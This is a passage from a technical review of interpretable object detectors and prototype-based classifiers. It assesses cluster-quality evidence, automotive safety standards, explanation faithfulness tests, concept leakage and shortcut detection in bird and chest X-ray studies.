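For CPD, Feifel also takes the distance between each correctly recognised part vector and its concept vector, subtracts the distance of a random background vector, and tests whether the average difference is zero. He rejects this hypothesis for all four parts at a significance level of 0.01.

The result adds little, because CPD recognises a part only if its vector lies within the critical distance. Feifel thus selected the part vectors for being close and then tested whether they were closer than background. The sample size also matters. The test statistic is

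$$t=\frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100,000 pairs, a mean difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation gives t = 3.2, which is significant at this level. The test also assumes that positions are independent, but one nearby person can contribute hundreds of positions that aren't.

### Changed images and a change of domain

A harder test is whether the arrangement holds on images unlike those used in training. Feifel altered the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of synthetic images and recalculated CPD's cluster quality. Training had included changes in brightness but none of the other three. Changing the hue had the largest effect, lowering the 99% version of the measure by 0.11 and the median version by 0.04. Changes in brightness and saturation had no measurable effect. Feifel calls the detector fairly robust, but he doesn't report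 how many more pedestrians it missed in the altered images. He also gives no corresponding figures for CSOS.

The change from synthetic images to photographs is more useful because Feifel reports both cluster quality and detection errors. This table gives the median cluster quality, along with results for clearly visible people within 24 metres. The miss rate counts only ghost detections as false positives. The cluster scores presumably come from the same MDLA models as the other two columns.

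| Detector and test images | Cluster quality | Miss rate | IoU of body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSOS, synthetic images | 0.52 | 2.71% | 90.0% |
| CPD, synthetic images | 0.85 | 2.44% | 91.0% |
| CPD, photographs | 0.69 | 9.98% | 60.1% |
| CPD after ConDA training, photographs | 0.83 | 3.09% | 66.7% |

In the three rows for CPD, higher cluster quality goes with a lower miss rate. Three cases aren't many, but a safety argument needs this kind of connection. If it held more widely, developers could use a fall in cluster quality as a warning.

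The CSOS results show that cluster quality can't be compared between designs. CSOS has the lowest cluster quality in the table but nearly the best miss rate. CPD on photographs has a higher cluster quality than CSOS on synthetic images, but almost four times the miss rate. A fixed value such as 0.7 therefore can't serve as a pass mark for every design.

### Does separation show more than successful training?

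Most of this evidence is circular. CSPP's loss includes the distance from pedestrian centres to the prototypes, with the opposite sign for background, and the box plots show nearly the same quantities. If the plots show separation, training has achieved what the loss rewarded.

Feifel anticipates part of this objection. He admits that anyone could measure the cluster quality of an ordinary detector in the same way, but argues that the reasons for its arrangement would remain a guess. When the structure is built in, the developer states in advance how the latent space should be arranged and why, and the measurement confirms or refutes this.

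Feifel is right that a successful prediction is worth more than a pattern noticed afterwards. The prediction can also fail, as it did for the CPD model that never marked a head. The plots use validation images, so they show that the arrangement extends beyond the training images. But he also used validation images to choose which version of each model to keep, so the plots aren't a fully independent test.

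The prediction also covers only distances. Under Requirement 2, the latent vectors should contain features of a pedestrian's centre. But each vector depends on a large area of the image, so the backbone could satisfy the loss by encoding the pavement on which most pedestrians stand. The plots would look the same either way on any images where people usually stand on pavements. To test what the arrangement represents, an auditor has to use images in which pedestrians and their usual surroundings appear separately.

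Such a test also needs a pass mark and enough people. Suppose developers required the detector to place at least 99% of clearly visible pedestrians within 24 metres on the correct side of its boundary. To establish this with 95% confidence, they would need to test 299 people without a failure. The Cityscapes validation set has 416 such people, which is enough only if the detector fails on none of them. For a requirement of 99.9%, they would need 2,995 people without a failure, more than the 2,083 in Feifel's synthetic validation set. These figures assume that failures are independent, so a test with several people from the same street scene would need more people.

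### What the standards for road vehicles ask

DO-178C applies to aircraft. The relevant standards for cars come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and deal more with the risk a vehicle poses than with how a network represents its input.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a software bug or a defective sensor. Feifel considers the standard useful for the software around the network, including the steps that prepare images and process boxes. But a detector that runs exactly as its developers built it and still misses a pedestrian at twilight hasn't malfunctioned in this sense.

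ISO 21448 calls for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system that works as designed. A triggering condition, such as motion blur, exposes the weakness and causes an error, which may lead to a dangerous failure of the vehicle. According to Feifel, the standard gives initial vehicle-level guidance but leaves open what counts as evidence for a single machine-learning component.

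Feifel treats lack of interpretability as one of these functional insufficiencies, alongside lack of robustness and lack of generalisation. This fits the standard's chain of causes poorly, because an unreadable latent space doesn't itself make a detector miss someone, whereas a lack of robustness can when motion blur exposes it. Poor interpretability makes such weaknesses harder to find. A developer who improves interpretability still has to show that the weaknesses themselves have become rarer.

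The newest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It came out in December 2024, though Feifel's dissertation describes it as still in development. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by, among other things, what ISO calls "output insufficiencies" of AI systems, and describes safety-related properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft also mentions verification and validation techniques and the evidence that an overall safety argument requires. But the document doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. In March 2026, a proposed second part with general requirements had the status 00.98, which is normally ISO's code for an abandoned proposal.

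Feifel notes that existing safety standards don't require interpretability, and the published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't mention it. A developer may still submit a traceability matrix or a cluster score as supporting evidence, but has to explain how it relates to the risk to pedestrians. Feifel outlines such an argument, using detection metrics to support the claim that the detector rarely misses clearly visible people nearby, and assurance metrics to support the claim that its functional insufficiencies have become less dangerous. He leaves open how robust the detector is, how reliable its confidence scores are, and what to do about the remaining detection errors.

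## Whether prototype explanations show what the model used

A good cluster score leaves open which pixels made the detector respond. Prototype explanations seem to settle this with a picture: a photograph with one region highlighted, next to a prototype that the region resembles. An auditor who accepts the picture accepts three claims:

- The model computed its score from the match with the prototype.
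- The highlighted region caused the match.
- A person who looks at the prototype can tell what it stands for.

The architecture can guarantee that the score comes from the prototype similarities. In CSPP, for example, only these similarities enter the centre confidence. But suppose a zebra crossing within the receptive field brings the latent vector at a pedestrian's centre close to a prototype. The confidence still comes from the prototype match, and the prototype map still peaks on the pedestrian's coat, so an auditor would have no reason to suspect that the crossing affected the score.

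Even the claim about the score holds only for the complete calculation. When Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet on bird photographs, 99.3% of the weights in its final layer were zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species. A picture of the five best matches omits most of these and may omit the ones that count against the species. The researchers also removed the prototypes that seemed to represent background, and average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. The drop is no larger than the variation between runs, but they take it as a sign that such prototypes still contribute to the classification.

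### Insertion, deletion and pointing tests

Researchers test whether a highlighted region mattered by changing the image and watching the model's output. In the deletion test, they remove pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is good, confidence falls early. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so with a good map, confidence rises early. The score for each test is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed, and a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

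Here is how two maps of the same detection might do in an insertion test:

| Share of pixels inserted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with map A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Confidence with map B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Both curves start with the empty image and end with the full one, so they differ only in the order in which pixels are added. For detectors, researchers can run the same tests but replace the confidence with the IoU between the new box and the true one.

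These tests are hard to interpret because half-erased images are unlike anything in the training data. Confidence may fall because the grey patch itself is unfamiliar input, whether or not it covered any evidence. Deletion also gives some correct maps low scores. If either a head or a pair of legs is enough for a detection, removing the head first changes confidence little, even though the detector did use it.

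The pointing game counts how often the map's highest value lies inside the labelled object, and its "energy" version measures what share of the map's total value lies there. Neither test uses the model's output, so both measure the map's agreement with the annotator. If a detector relies on a zebra crossing outside the labelled object, a faithful map highlights the crossing and fails the test.

### PIEDet's response maps against heat maps

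Xiang and colleagues ran all of these tests on PIEDet's prototype response maps and on five kinds of heat map. Three of the heat maps represent the main approaches:

- Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature would change the class score. It turns them into one weight per feature channel and adds up the weighted channels.
- D-RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records how the detections change. It needs no access to the inside of the network.
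- ODAM also uses gradients, but it makes a separate map for each detection and can explain the box as well as the class.

The table gives insertion and deletion scores for class confidence:

| Test images | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Peak inside object | Share of map inside object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.577 | 27% | 15% |
| | D-RISE | 0.070 | 0.394 | 46% | 13% |
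| | ODAM | 0.191 | 0.357 | 41% | 36% |
| | PIEDet | 0.162 | 0.379 | 40% | 40% |
| RTTS | Grad-CAM | 0.039 | 0.327 | 16% | 9% |
| | D-RISE | 0.066 | 0.278 | 37% | 7% |
| | ODAM | 0.090 | 0.271 | 18% | 17% |
| | PIEDet | 0.101 | 0.279 | 16% | 18% |
| VOC2012 with synthetic fog | Grad-CAM | 0.154 | 0.563 | 46% | 33% |
| | D-RISE | 0.267 | 0.423 | 75% | 30% |
| | ODAM | 0.300 | 0.384 | 66% | 55% |
| | PIEDet | 0.307 | 0.406 | 69% | 66% |

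PIEDet's maps score clearly better than Grad-CAM's on insertion and deletion, but not clearly better than ODAM's. ODAM has the better deletion score on all three datasets and the better insertion score on ExDark. PIEDet has the better insertion score on the other two datasets, but only by about 0.01, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods from a single training run.

This is a weak result for a map whose values come directly from calculating the class score. One likely reason is that a response map shows where latent vectors matched the prototype, while the tests change pixels, and a vector depends on pixels far from its position. The displayed map also differs from the quantities the detector uses. Xiang and colleagues average the responses of the three feature maps, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a position on a large car has responses of 0.1, 0.2 and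 0.9, from the finest map to the coarsest, and a patch of road has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages are 0.40 and 0.47, so the road is brighter on the displayed map, although the only strong response is on the car. Rescaling also hides how strong the responses were, because a class with a maximum of 0.02 gets as bright a peak as one with a maximum of 0.9.

The strangest results are the pointing scores on RTTS, where PIEDet's peak lies inside the object in only 16% of cases, compared with 37% for D-RISE. PIEDet's training loss rewards high responses inside labelled boxes and low ones outside, so even a good score would partly reflect that training. Averaging over the three maps might contribute to the low score, but Xiang and colleagues don't explain it.

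The protocol favours PIEDet in one respect, because it uses one map per class for all objects of that class in the image. This takes away ODAM's main advantage, which is that it explains single detections. The protocol also includes only detections with the correct class and with a confidence and an IoU above 0.5, so it leaves out the false alarms, which would interest an auditor more. Xiang and colleagues don't state whether the heat maps explain PIEDet or ordinary YOLOv8. If they explain YOLOv8, some of the differences come from the detectors and not from the maps.

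PIEDet has a much clearer advantage in speed and memory use. ODAM took between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as PIEDet and needed at least nine times as much memory, while D-RISE took between 21 and 66 times as long. These differences matter for a system that has to explain detections while a car is moving, but an auditor who examines a few thousand images after training can usually wait for a slower method.

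### Regions that didn't cause the match

The same gap between positions and pixels affects prototype classifiers. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call it spatial explanation misalignment.

They measure it by changing the image. If the highlighted region alone caused the match, changes elsewhere should have no effect. Two of their measures are

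$$\text{similarity change}=\frac{|s-s'|}{s},\qquad \text{location change}=1-\text{IoU}(B,B')$$

where s is the similarity to the prototype, B is the box around the highlighted region, and the primes mark the values after the change. If noise in the background lowers the similarity from 4 to 3, the similarity change is 25%. If the highlighted box moves sideways by half its width, the IoU is 1/3 and the location change is 67%.

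Schlinge and colleagues applied these measures to bird photographs by adding weak random noise everywhere outside the box. They drew the box using a method that traces the similarity back through the layers to the pixels, which should locate the evidence better than enlarging the prototype map, as Chen and colleagues did for ProtoPNet. Even so, ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on larger areas than the pictures showed. The highlighted regions were most reliable for PIP-Net.

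Sacha and colleagues also propose a way to compensate for misalignment, and report that it works on existing models. A more radical remedy is a backbone with a small receptive field, so that a vector can't depend on distant pixels. That is difficult in a detector such as CSP, because the vector at a pedestrian's centre is used to predict the pedestrian's height. If the pedestrian is 160 pixels high, that vector must contain information about a head and feet that are each about 80 pixels away. A detector could use small receptive fields for recognising parts and large ones for predicting boxes, but then the boxes would depend on evidence that the part maps don't show.

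### Similarity that people can't see

Even if the highlighted region did cause the match, a person may misjudge what the network found similar about it. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in two experiments on ProtoPNet, showing that specially computed noise and JPEG compression artefacts could each mislead the prototype matching and produce incoherent decisions.

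Noise that people barely notice can have such effects because it changes many numbers at once. A ProtoPNet crop of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of all of them, with weights of equal size. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, but if someone chooses the direction of every change, the effects add up and the feature moves about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528). Small changes in the latent space can also have a large effect. With 128 numbers per vector, shifting each by 0.08 can bring a patch from a distance of 1 to 0.1 from a prototype, which raises ProtoPNet's similarity from 0.69 to 4.61.

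The compression experiment is more worrying for an audit because the problem it shows can arise without an attacker. If the training photographs of one class come from a source that compresses its images more heavily, the network can learn to identify that class by the compression artefacts, while the explanation would still show one bird's wing next to another.

PIP-Net's alignment loss is meant to address this problem. Schlinge and colleagues tested how well it works by altering brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, adding noise and blur, and slightly compressing the images, all at once. PIP-Net's prototypes changed less in both location and strength than those of the other models. The other models had also seen altered images in training, so the alignment loss probably explains part of the difference. But the test covers only mild, ordinary changes, and noise computed to fool PIP-Net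 might still succeed.

ProtoPNet's prototypes were less stable on a dataset of ten kinds of animal than on datasets of bird species or car models. Schlinge and colleagues suspect that the model can solve an easier task with simpler features. If so, instability could be a worse problem for detectors, whose classes are often as broad as "car" or "person".

### What people make of prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from four methods in studies with nearly 1,000 participants: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet (which builds its decision from small image patches) and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). The explanations made people trust the predictions, even wrong ones, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

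*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the study's design. Participants had to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which people do inconsistently. The study also sorted prototypes by class and hid the similarity values, although many of these models use those values to add up evidence from all prototypes. Participants therefore saw only part of the calculation and might have done better with all of it. The objection is weaker against the finding about trust, because explanations for ordinary users often leave out the numbers too.

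An auditor's task also differs from the one in *HIVE*, where participants had to decide whether to believe a single prediction. An auditor can look at hundreds of matches to one prototype and see what they have in common. There appears to be no comparable user study of prototype-based detectors for either task.

Looking at many of a prototype's matches helps only if they have something in common. To check this, Schlinge and colleagues used the bird dataset's body-part labels to count which parts each prototype highlighted across the test images. Agreement was low for all models and only slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype could seem to stand for one part in a single photograph but usually covered several across the test set. PIP-Net had done much better on a similar measure in its original evaluation, which used only the ten training images closest to each prototype. An auditor who looks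 only at the best matches may therefore overestimate how consistent a prototype is.

Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, address the problem of duplicate prototypes. In one of their examples, six of ten ProtoPNet prototypes show nearly the same wing pattern. Their model, DAPL, processes the image through ten parallel attention heads and ties each of a species' ten prototypes to a different head. They score the result with two measures. Coverage is high if most prototypes match labelled parts and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is

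$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{\text{redundancy}+\text{imbalance}}{2}$$

where redundancy is the overlap between prototypes on the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. DAPL raised coverage from ProtoPNet's 0.443 to 0.589 and diversity from 0.152 to 0.277. With an extra loss that penalises matches in the background, diversity reached 0.427. Accuracy also rose, from 76.1% to 81.7%.

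This is progress on redundancy, but it may make misalignment worse. Attention can bring information from the whole image into every position, so ten prototypes that highlight ten different parts could still depend on the same evidence. Lin and Wright's measurements of where the prototypes respond can't rule this out.

### How a named unit can carry more than its name

Concept bottleneck models predict human-labelled concepts, such as "curved beak", and then compute the class from them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires each concept's unit to predict that concept but doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. Information that reaches the class prediction through a concept's unit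 but isn't part of the concept is called leakage.

Suppose a detector had a unit for "leg" and computed its confidence from that unit. The unit might output 0.91 for a leg on a pavement and 0.97 for a leg on a zebra crossing. A person would read both values as "leg present", but the next layer can learn to use the difference as evidence of a crossing, where pedestrians are more likely. Rounding both values to 1 would prevent this.

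Almudévar and colleagues close it during training by adding a loss that requires the label alone to predict the unit's value. With one unit per yes-or-no concept, it reduces to

$$L=\tfrac12\,(z-t)^2$$

where z is the unit's value before random noise is added, and the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss pulls all examples of a leg towards the same value. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the next layer can hardly use a difference of 0.06. CPD's cluster loss has a similar form, but CPD adds no noise to hide the differences that remain.

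Removing leakage can reduce accuracy, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything that determines the class. Some researchers therefore consider a degree of leakage necessary. That may be reasonable if accuracy is the aim, but an auditor then has to find out what information is leaking.

### An audit of concept bottleneck models on bird photographs

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of concept bottleneck models' accuracy the concepts can explain. CUB is the bird dataset also used for ProtoPNet, and the version usually used for concept bottleneck models has 112 concepts. They gave simple classifiers the true concept labels of each photograph but not the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while models that see the image and supposedly reason through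 the same concepts often exceed 70%.

The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit. A single worker labelled each photograph, sometimes incorrectly, and a model may detect a slight curve in a beak where the label records only yes or no. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the additional accuracy comes from.

The training labels are part of the answer. Most researchers give every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, so a photograph that shows only a bird's head can be labelled "grey legs". These shared labels match the labels of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model that predicted exactly what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82%, yet the ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 94.8%. It can score that high only by identifying the species and predicting the concepts typical of it.

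Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the class really depends on the concept scores. They trained a new linear classifier on those scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's own. They did this for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score:

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores alone |
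|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |

The embedding model loses up to 15 points when the classifier receives only its scores, so the numbers that a person can inspect leave out some of the evidence the model uses. The ordinary model loses much less. Its scores contain nearly all the information it uses, but also far more than the concepts' names suggest.

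To locate the source, Saralajew and colleagues varied the backbone's receptive field and again predicted the species from the concept scores alone:

| Area that each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

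With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, species accuracy is close to what the true concept labels support. Most of the additional information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the local patch, though changing the backbone may have had other effects. Training the concepts and the species together raised species accuracy for the same patches from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, because the species loss shifted the concept scores towards values that improved species prediction.

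Small patches didn't ensure that the model used the right part of the bird. When concepts were labelled by species, the model's highest response lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the belly, because the head identifies the species and the species determines the label. When each photograph was labelled separately, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Blurring parts of the bird gave similar results. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

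Blurring the relevant part lowered the embedding model's scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, but someone comparing the scores before and after would find almost nothing to explain the new prediction.

### Evidence that concept units can be interchangeable

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) report a more favourable result on the same dataset. They trained several models separately, then combined the concept units of one with the final layer of another. If a model's concept units encoded information in a way that only its own final layer could use, the combination should fail. For ordinary models, accuracy fell by only 0.49 points on average.

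The two results are compatible. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's final layers identify the species from the true concept labels in at least 98% of cases, far above 37.5%, so they presumably used the same labels for every image of a species. Two models trained on such labels can both learn to infer the belly's colour from the head. Their units would then be interchangeable even though both respond to the head instead of the belly, so a swap test, which detects codes private to one model, would miss the shared shortcut.

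The swap test did detect private codes in a second experiment, with drawings of coloured shapes. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reduced the weight of the concept labels in training, the models still solved their task almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to chance after a swap. Leakage therefore depends heavily on how strongly the labels constrain training. Accuracy after a swap roughly doubled when the researchers trained one set of concept units with five final layers, each missing a random fifth of the concepts.

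### Which detector designs are exposed

The paths that Saralajew and colleagues identify also exist in structured detectors. Large receptive fields are common to all of them. Joint training is common too, since the losses for boxes and classes usually help to shape the same features as the prototypes or concept vectors. The designs differ mainly in what can go around the prototypes and in how much a match can carry:

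| Design | What goes around the prototypes or concept vectors | What a match can carry beyond its name |
|---|---|---|
| CSPP | The predicted height | Typical surroundings of a pedestrian's centre |
| CPD | The whole calculation of boxes and confidences | Context around a body part, though this affects only the part map |
| ProtoP-OD with softmax | Nothing from the image | Almost anything, through small differences between 300 activations |
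| ProtoP-OD with winner-takes-all | Nothing from the image | Context that decides which prototype wins, and the pattern of winners |
| PIEDet | The box coordinates | Context, and the length of the latent vector |

As in the worst case of the concept embedding model, CPD's confidence doesn't come from the part scores. But its labels are better because they mark only what is visible in each image, so training doesn't reward CPD for predicting a hidden leg from a visible head.

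ProtoP-OD with softmax has the opposite weakness. All the information passes through the prototypes, but the transformer can learn to use patterns in the weak activations that the prototypes' names don't describe. Winner-takes-all removes these small differences in activation, but it doesn't ensure that the winning prototypes represent what their names suggest.

PIEDet scores matches by a dot product, so the length of the latent vector affects the score. Saralajew and colleagues found that the lengths of the feature and weight vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in an ordinary concept bottleneck model's scores. When they removed the influence of length, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. CSPP and CPD avoid this problem by using distances.

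An auditor can run the blurring test on any of these detectors that has suitable labels. For CPD, the auditor would blur a pedestrian's legs, then an equally large area elsewhere on the body, and record the leg score and the box's confidence each time. If blurring the legs changes the confidence but not the leg score, the detector used something about the legs that the score doesn't capture.

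## Finding shortcuts and unfamiliar objects

An auditor who blurs a pedestrian's legs to test a detector already suspects that the legs matter. Shortcuts and unfamiliar objects are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They are a good practical test of built-in structure because it should help an auditor find more of them than tools fitted to an ordinary model do. For shortcuts, the evidence here on built-in structure comes from image classifiers, while some of the evidence on fitted tools comes from ordinary detectors.

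### Removing background prototypes from a bird classifier

In ProtoPNet, a shortcut can have its own prototype, such as a patch of water that counts as evidence for a seabird. Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, tested two ways of removing such prototypes. They trained ProtoPNet on the usual photographs of 200 bird species and found that, on average, 206 of its 2,000 prototypes came from patches that didn't overlap the bird at all. Some of these had substantial weights in the final layer, so they contributed to the classification.

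The simpler method deletes these prototypes and refits the final layer. Average accuracy was 77.8% before the deletion, 77.0% after it and 77.6% after refitting. (The paper's conclusion gives a loss of 1.4% for this method, which doesn't match these figures.)

The other method replaces the prototypes that a user rejects. Each rejected prototype becomes an "antitype", a fixed point in the latent space that repels prototypes during further training. The penalty is ProtoPNet's similarity divided by its maximum. With a small constant of 0.0001, the penalty is 1 for a prototype at the same point as an antitype, 0.5 at distance 0.1, and 0.08 at distance 1. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes were still on the background, all on new patches. After five rounds none were left there, and the number of prototypes at least 75% on the bird had risen from 1,077 to 1,583. Accuracy fell to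 74.9%.

Gerstenberger and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about 350 clicks, far less work than masking the background in every training image. But each click records only a rejection, and someone who checks all 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds has to look at 10,000 pictures. In the experiment, a program simulated the user with bird outlines from the dataset. It accepted any prototype whose patch touched the bird, so a patch of branch with one claw on it would have passed.

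More seriously, the researchers judged success by where the patches lay. The tests of spatial misalignment showed that a vector located on a bird can also depend on the water around it. Accuracy can't show whether this happened, because the test photographs show birds in the same surroundings as the training photographs. Deleting 206 prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the background hardly mattered, or because the remaining prototypes carried the same information.

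### Making a classifier forget a shortcut

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tested a similar repair on images without the shortcut. Their method, ProtoPDebug, also works on ProtoPNet. In each round, a user looks at every prototype on the training images that it matches best. If a match looks like a shortcut, the method cuts out the highlighted region, computes its latent vector and adds this vector to a list of forbidden ones. Further training then includes a forgetting loss:

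$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\ \max_{p\in P_c,\ f\in F_c} s(p,f)$$

C is the number of classes, P and F are the prototypes and forbidden vectors of class c, and s is ProtoPNet's similarity. Suppose a class has two prototypes, at distances of 0.1 and 1 from a forbidden vector. Their similarities are 4.61 and 0.69, so the loss acts only on the first prototype. Once training has moved that prototype to a distance of 2, its similarity is 0.22 and the loss acts on the second. Because the forbidden vectors stay on the list, the loss also discourages the model from learning the same shortcut again. A second loss keeps prototypes close to regions the user marked as good.

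In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and put a coloured square into the training images of three of them, using a different colour for each. The test images had no squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test than one trained on clean images. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched the model trained on clean images. An older method penalises prototypes for responding to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. It didn't match the clean model even with masks for all the training images.

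The test would have exposed a model that still relied on the squares, so it is good evidence that the repair worked. It doesn't test whether people can find shortcuts with prototypes, because the researchers supplied the three squares themselves. ProtoPDebug also sometimes picked up water, a natural shortcut that wasn't on the list.

The second experiment used natural backgrounds and several rounds of feedback. The researchers chose five species for which backgrounds misled ProtoPNet especially badly. Its first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user had rejected the branches for one species, the model turned to a chain that appeared in the photographs, and the user rejected that too. After two rounds, the user accepted all the prototypes. The score here is F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best:

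| Species | F1 with ProtoPNet | F1 with ProtoPDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Class 6 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Class 8 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Class 14 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Class 15 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The paper reports an average gain of 0.08, but the averages it lists differ by 0.06. More than half of the total gain comes from one species. The prototypes' shift onto the birds was clearer than the improvement in predictions, with the precision of the highlighted regions rising from 0.68 to 0.88.

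Bontempelli and colleagues also tried to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, a task on which classifiers tend to rely on marks from the equipment or on text in the image. They trained on one pair of image collections and tested on another, where repairing the model raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so if the score refers to the COVID class, labeling every image positive would give an F1 of 0.51. The repaired model may have stopped relying on shortcuts without learning much about the disease.

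ProtoPDebug assumes that a shortcut affects ProtoPNet's output only if a prototype matches it. This holds for the coloured squares, but is a less safe assumption for context that leaks into the vector of a real body part, because the user would see a wing and accept the prototype.

Another problem with transferring the method to a detector is that users must recognise what a prototype stands for before they can reject it. CSPP's prototypes are too hard to tell apart for this, but some of ProtoP-OD's have recognisable meanings. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest future research on prototypes for predicting boxes.

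### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Neither of these repairs shows whether an auditor with an ordinary model would have found the same shortcuts. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, come closer to testing this. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted one of three artefacts in the positive training images: a hospital tag in the corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images.

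The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion, so the usual score improved as the models relied more on the shortcut. At 100%, both types of classifier scored almost perfectly, so an auditor who looked only at this score would have preferred the worst model.

Sun and colleagues examined one classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, with five post-hoc methods. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, LIME and SHAP estimate how much each image region contributes to the output, and Gifsplanation alters the image until the prediction changes. The other classifier, Attri-Net, is interpretable by design but has no prototypes. It maps the evidence for each disease, then computes the prediction from these maps with a simple linear model.

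Sun and colleagues used two measures. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the explanation's top-ranked 10% of pixels. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.1. The second is the correlation between the explanations with and without the artefact, which should be low if the artefact changed the prediction. Both measures use only images in which adding or removing the artefact reversed the prediction, so the researchers knew that the model had relied on it.

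Attri-Net and SHAP did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, which only Attri-Net highlighted in a form a person could read. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation gave the artefact about the same score whether or not the model relied on it, so an auditor could not use it to tell a good model from a bad one.

Sun and colleagues take Attri-Net's result as support for models that are interpretable by design. That support is limited because the two classifiers may have used the artefacts differently. SHAP's maps for the ResNet-50 tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net's also highlighted signs of heart disease. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect a real difference between the models, in which case the experiment compares two models as well as two kinds of explanation. The experiment also included no human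 auditors. Its measures can only be calculated if the artefact's location is known, while an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has to notice it first.

Other studies suggest that this step is difficult. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that heat maps can indicate reliance on an artefact that the model doesn't use. Such a false alarm wastes an auditor's time and may lead developers to try to repair a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares heat maps, influential training examples and extracted concepts, and finds that these explanations often contain a lot of information about the shortcut, but in a form that people can't easily perceive. If so, software that compares thousands of explanations and shows the auditor the unusual ones may be part of the remedy, and it wouldn't require retraining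 the model.

### Tracing background use in ordinary detectors

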